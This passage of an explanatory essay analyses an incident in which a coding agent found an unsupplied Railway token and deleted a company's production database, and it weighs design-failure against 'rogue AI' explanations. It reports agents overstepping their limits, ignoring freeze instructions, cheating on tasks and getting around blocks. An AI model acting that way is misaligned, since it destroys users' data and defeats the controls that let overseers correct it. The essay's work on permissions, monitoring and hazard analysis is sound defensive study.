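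Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane says every Railway token had full authority, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose. Crane also says the backups disappeared with the volume, while Abdelwahab says the company kept separate disaster backups offsite and the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane wrote before the recovery, when Railway still could not tell him whether it was possible.

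The headline of Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, gives the popular "rogue AI" explanation. Crane seems to support it by quoting a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism warns that the confession is not wholly reliable. A language model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake without a record of what caused it. But Railway confirms the token and the command, so the main facts don't depend on the confession.

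### Permissions and backups

Crane's own remedies fit the design-failure framing, since none of his five demands concerns the model's motives. He wants confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens with narrower powers, backups stored away from the original data, published recovery times, and safety rules enforced by software instead of left to the model.

A token that could only change domains would have made the deletion fail, whatever led the agent to attempt it. But the tokens Abdelwahab describes differ mainly in where they work, from a whole account down to one project or environment. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live service, a token limited to production could still have deleted the production volume. Crane therefore asks for tokens that customers can also limit by operation.

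Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion command sent directly by software took effect at once. That rule suited scripts that an engineer wrote for a known purpose, but not an agent choosing its own steps. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that software commands now have the same 48-hour delay. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so the delay would have been ample at PocketOS. But 48 hours would be too short for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the month, which is one reason to keep separate backups.

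A fixed set of actions restricts an agent only if the agent can't reach other credentials. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's official connection for AI tools, which offers such a set, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This is too strong. The agent at PocketOS found a token and sent the command directly, which it could have done even if the official connection had been perfectly safe.

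### Instructions and stop conditions

The agent was operating under written safety rules. One that it quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user had asked for them. The wording did not cover deleting a storage volume, which is not a git command, although an experienced engineer would see that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to a database. The agent also quoted an emphatic rule against guessing, which by its own account it had broken.

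A better specification would include a stop condition, a rule for when the agent should give up and ask. For example, if a credential fails, the agent should report it and wait, and it should never use a credential that nobody supplied for the task. Such a rule takes almost no effort to write, and the experiments on impossible programming tasks suggest that giving models an acceptable way to stop can greatly reduce cheating by some of them.

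But instructions don't always work. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted user Jason Lemkin's database during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, according to Fortune (2025). Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed that failure to a bug in how the product enforced its limits, so the model may not have been the only cause.

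Instructions can reduce how often an agent tries something dangerous, while permissions limit what happens when it does. If a firm's agents encounter 1,000 failed credentials a year and a clear stop condition works 99% of the time, the firm can still expect an agent to carry on in ten cases a year. Those ten cases will probably be harmless if the agents can't reach any credential that allows them to delete live data.

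### Approval steps that people will read

Abdelwahab points out that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Requiring the agent to ask a person first might have prevented the deletion, but an approval step can fail in the same way as any other human review. Fortune (2026) describes a similar case in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev's coding agent erased a live website and its database after a set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev, who eventually recovered the data, wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out the changes end to end.

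If an agent asks the engineer for permission 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, she will see a dangerous one about every ten days, among 999 harmless ones. By then she will probably be approving requests without reading them. If the agent needs permission only for actions that can't be undone, she might get two requests a month and could spend ten minutes on each. Making most actions reversible therefore also makes approval more effective, because fewer actions need it.

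The wording of the request also matters, because an engineer asked to approve deleting volume "3d2c42fb" has nothing to check. Crane suggests a warning that names the service using the volume. The warning should come from the cloud provider's records rather than the agent, since an agent that has mistaken production for staging will repeat the mistake in its description. Crane also wants the confirmation sent through a separate channel, such as a text message, so that the agent can't supply it.

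### Testing and training the model

None of these measures changes the model. If the cause is a disposition, meaning a tendency the model shows across many situations, the same model may search for credentials at the next firm that uses it.

Developers can test for this by building a harmless copy of the PocketOS set-up, with a broken credential and a powerful token in an unrelated file, and running the agent many times. If the agent leaves the token alone in all of 50 runs, its true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 6%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs with no misuse. Developers would also need to vary the task, because a model could learn to leave tokens alone and still edit a log or disable a test when stuck.

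Microsoft AI has proposed a general rule for such cases in its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The company published the code as a draft for consultation in September 2026 and intends it to guide its models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. At PocketOS, a model that followed this rule would have reported the broken credential and left the work unfinished.

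The concern behind the draft is much broader than deleted databases. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's prediction that AI will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and its description of controlling such systems as "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it describes how the company wants its models to behave and is not evidence that they do. The rule will be hard to teach if graders keep rewarding only finished tasks.

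In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct to about zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

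If this holds more widely, a developer who responds to PocketOS by training a model on hundreds of examples of stray tokens may get a model that passes tests about stray tokens but few others. Teaching the model why people limit an agent's access may work better in cases the training examples don't cover. The result comes from older models and fictional dilemmas, so it doesn't show how well such training would work when an agent is stuck in a long coding task.

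### The safeguards compared

The earlier failures in welfare, medicine and hiring call for different safeguards from those at PocketOS:

| | Biased output | Over-reliance | Brittle specification | Rogue behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cause | Labels, data or thresholds that serve one group worse | Reviewers who lack the time, evidence or motive to check | Rules, instructions or permissions that do not fit some cases | A tendency, learned in training, to pursue something other than the intended task |
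| Main safeguard | A better label and more representative data, judged by a stated measure of fairness | Fewer decisions to review, with independent evidence and time to use it | Narrow permissions, reversible actions and stop conditions | Training that changes the tendency, with outside limits in case it fails |
| Test before release | Compare errors between groups, using more than one label | Plant errors and count how many reviewers catch | Run unusual and broken cases in a copy of the real setting | Run varied tasks in which breaking a rule would help |
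| Signal to watch in use | Error rates or successful appeals that differ between groups | Very short review times, or overrides that turn out to be wrong | Repeated complaints about one type of case, or actions that software blocks | Attempts to get around a block or to hide an action |
| What the safeguard misses | Bias in the outcome records, and groups that nobody compared | Errors that the reviewer shares with the system, and cases she never sees | Cases that nobody foresaw | Tendencies that the tests do not trigger, and models that recognise a test |

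A safeguard against one failure can make another worse. Suppose the welfare agency responds to a brittle rule by sending every unusual claim to a caseworker. If that triples her workload, she may start confirming the tool's flags without reading the files. Rules for unusual claims can also bring back bias if most of those claims come from one group. Fixing one fairness gap can also create another, as Amsterdam found.

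A blocked action is also ambiguous, because either a bad instruction or an unwanted aim can lead an agent to attempt it. The agency would need to read the instruction and the record of the agent's actions before deciding which column of the table applied.

### Hazard analysis, step by step

Engineers in other industries have methods for finding such problems before an accident. One of the most influential is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a matter of control. They identify who or what can give commands, what information they act on, and how a command could be dangerous.

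Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company reconstructed from public documents. They chose it over several older methods, including fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to parts that failed. But at PocketOS the token was valid, and Railway's software did what a valid token authorized. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA looks for hazards among components that each work "as designed".

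An analyst begins with the losses that the people involved consider unacceptable. For PocketOS, one such loss is that customers permanently lose their booking records. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. One hazard here is that a program working on staging can permanently delete live data. This hazard existed as soon as the token and the agent were on the same machine, so PocketOS could in principle have found it long before the deletion in April.

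The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. In this case, programs working on staging must not be able to permanently delete live data. A second constraint is that if live data disappears anyway, staff must be able to restore it within, say, an hour.

The analyst then maps how control passes through the system. An engineer instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to Railway's software, and that software changes the stored data. Information should flow in the opposite direction. The analyst also records what each controller assumes, and at PocketOS much of this was false. Crane thought the token could only change domains. The agent, by its own account, treated the volume as part of staging. Railway's software treated every request with a valid token as intended.

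The analyst next considers each command on the map. STPA recognises four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from PocketOS |
|---|---|
| It is missing when the system needs it | The agent does not stop and report the failed credential |
| It creates a hazard | The agent orders the deletion of a volume that holds live data |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Railway's software deletes the volume before anyone can object |
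| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The token keeps its authority between the jobs that need it |

Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. The agent might order the wrong deletion because the identifier does not show which environment the volume belongs to. The token might have too much authority because the page for creating it does not list the token's permissions. Each scenario leads to a specific requirement, such as showing the environment in the identifier or listing the permissions on the page.

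This analysis is easy to write in hindsight, and an analyst working in March might have missed the token. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different maps and find different hazards. The best evidence that STPA adds something comes from Mylius (2025). In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for controlling an AI system and found that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

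STPA also takes a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes cost as the main obstacle to its use and presents a tool that uses a language model to do part of the analysis. When the researchers applied STPA to their own tool, they found further hazards. For example, somebody could tamper with the description of a system to steer the analysis, or the tool could email a report with unresolved errors.

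### An agent that searches for a way around

Most machines don't look for gaps in their safeguards, but the agent at PocketOS did so in a small way when it searched for another credential. Whether STPA can deal with this depends on how the analyst states the constraint. "Do not use the domain token" covers only one route to the data, while "No program working on staging can permanently delete live data" covers every route, whether the agent is confused or determined.

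Enforcing the broader constraint is harder. Suppose there are 20 ways to reach the live data, and the analyst finds and closes 19 of them. An accident equally likely to follow any of the 20 has a 5% chance of getting through. An agent that tries five different routes at random has a 25% chance of finding the open one, and an agent that tries all 20 is certain to find it. A nearly complete analysis therefore protects well against accidents but poorly against a persistent search.

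Monitoring can improve these odds because an agent that tries five routes must hit at least one closed route, and usually several, before it finishes. If the software pauses the agent at the first blocked attempt and alerts someone, the agent gets one try instead of five, and its chance of reaching the data falls back to 5%.

The pause has to be automatic. Carlucci and colleagues identified a 30-minute monitoring delay as a gap in published safety frameworks, given how quickly an agent can act. That delay is 200 times as long as the deletion at PocketOS took. The records also need to be stored where the agent cannot change them, so that it cannot hide a blocked attempt.

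Containment applies the same principle by giving the agent a separate machine with nothing valuable on it. In September 2026, Railway began offering all its customers isolated machines for coding agents, according to its *Changelog #0308* (2026). Customers can destroy the machine when the task is done. They can also connect it to their private network so the agent can work with existing databases, but the protection then depends on what the connection allows.

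Carlucci and colleagues include the agent's abilities in their analysis. One hazard they identify is that safeguards "do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level" of the model in use. For example, a company might set limits for one model, then install a better one that gets around them in a way the first did not. Hazard analysis can show that this could happen, but only testing the new model can show whether it has. Carlucci's team and Mylius therefore both recommend using STPA alongside model tests.

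### Where the two framings agree and conflict

Both explanations give PocketOS reason to remove the token, keep separate backups and require approval for permanent deletions. These measures limit the damage whether an agent is badly instructed or has an unwanted aim, so the firm can act before it knows which kind it had.

The two explanations conflict more over spending. A firm like PocketOS should spend on permissions and backups first under either explanation, because replacing a token takes minutes, while 3,000 test runs take time and money, and the firm can't retrain Claude whatever the tests show. A developer such as Anthropic has a choice, because better training could reach every customer, including those who leave powerful tokens unsecured. If most future damage will come from careless set-ups, the developer should put more money into safer defaults and clearer warnings. If models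 are acquiring a general habit of getting around obstacles, it should put more into training and into tests that models do not recognise as tests. Wishful thinking could affect either choice, as Caetano and colleagues warned in 2022 that organisations have an incentive to underestimate risk when the assessment leaves room for judgement.

The design-failure explanation supports giving agents more autonomy than the "rogue AI" explanation does. Once an agent can reach only a disposable copy of the system, its owner can let it work alone overnight, because the worst likely result is a ruined copy. Someone worried about rogue behaviour would object that a night alone also gives the agent more time to search for a route the designers failed to block, and would give it more freedom only as evidence about its behaviour accumulated.

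Microsoft's rule has a drawback here too. If an agent gets stuck on 50 of 500 tasks and stops each time, people have to finish or unblock all 50, including some where a workaround would have been harmless. A designer who blames failures on specifications might readily accept this, since the 50 reports show where the instructions or credentials need repair, but a manager who bought the agent to save labour might not.

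The explanations also differ over who must act. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) distinguishes the developer, which sets a system's default behaviour, the deployer, which gives it access, and the user, who makes the request. At PocketOS, Anthropic and Cursor were developers, and PocketOS was both deployer and user. Railway doesn't fit any of the three roles, yet it made the most important repair. Crane directs most of his demands at Railway and Cursor. He says little about his own firm's decision to keep the token in a file the agent could read, except that he wouldn't have stored it there if he had known what the token could do. Under the "rogue AI" explanation, Anthropic must act instead, since only the model's developer can change its dispositions for every customer. Crane left that question for a later post.

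Even within one company, responsibility can be unclear. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' public documents name someone who can expand a system's deployment before an audit, but nobody who can cut it back. The companies may have given someone that authority without publishing it. If they haven't, an engineer who discovered a dangerous permission or a dangerous tendency would have nobody to report it to who had clear authority to act.
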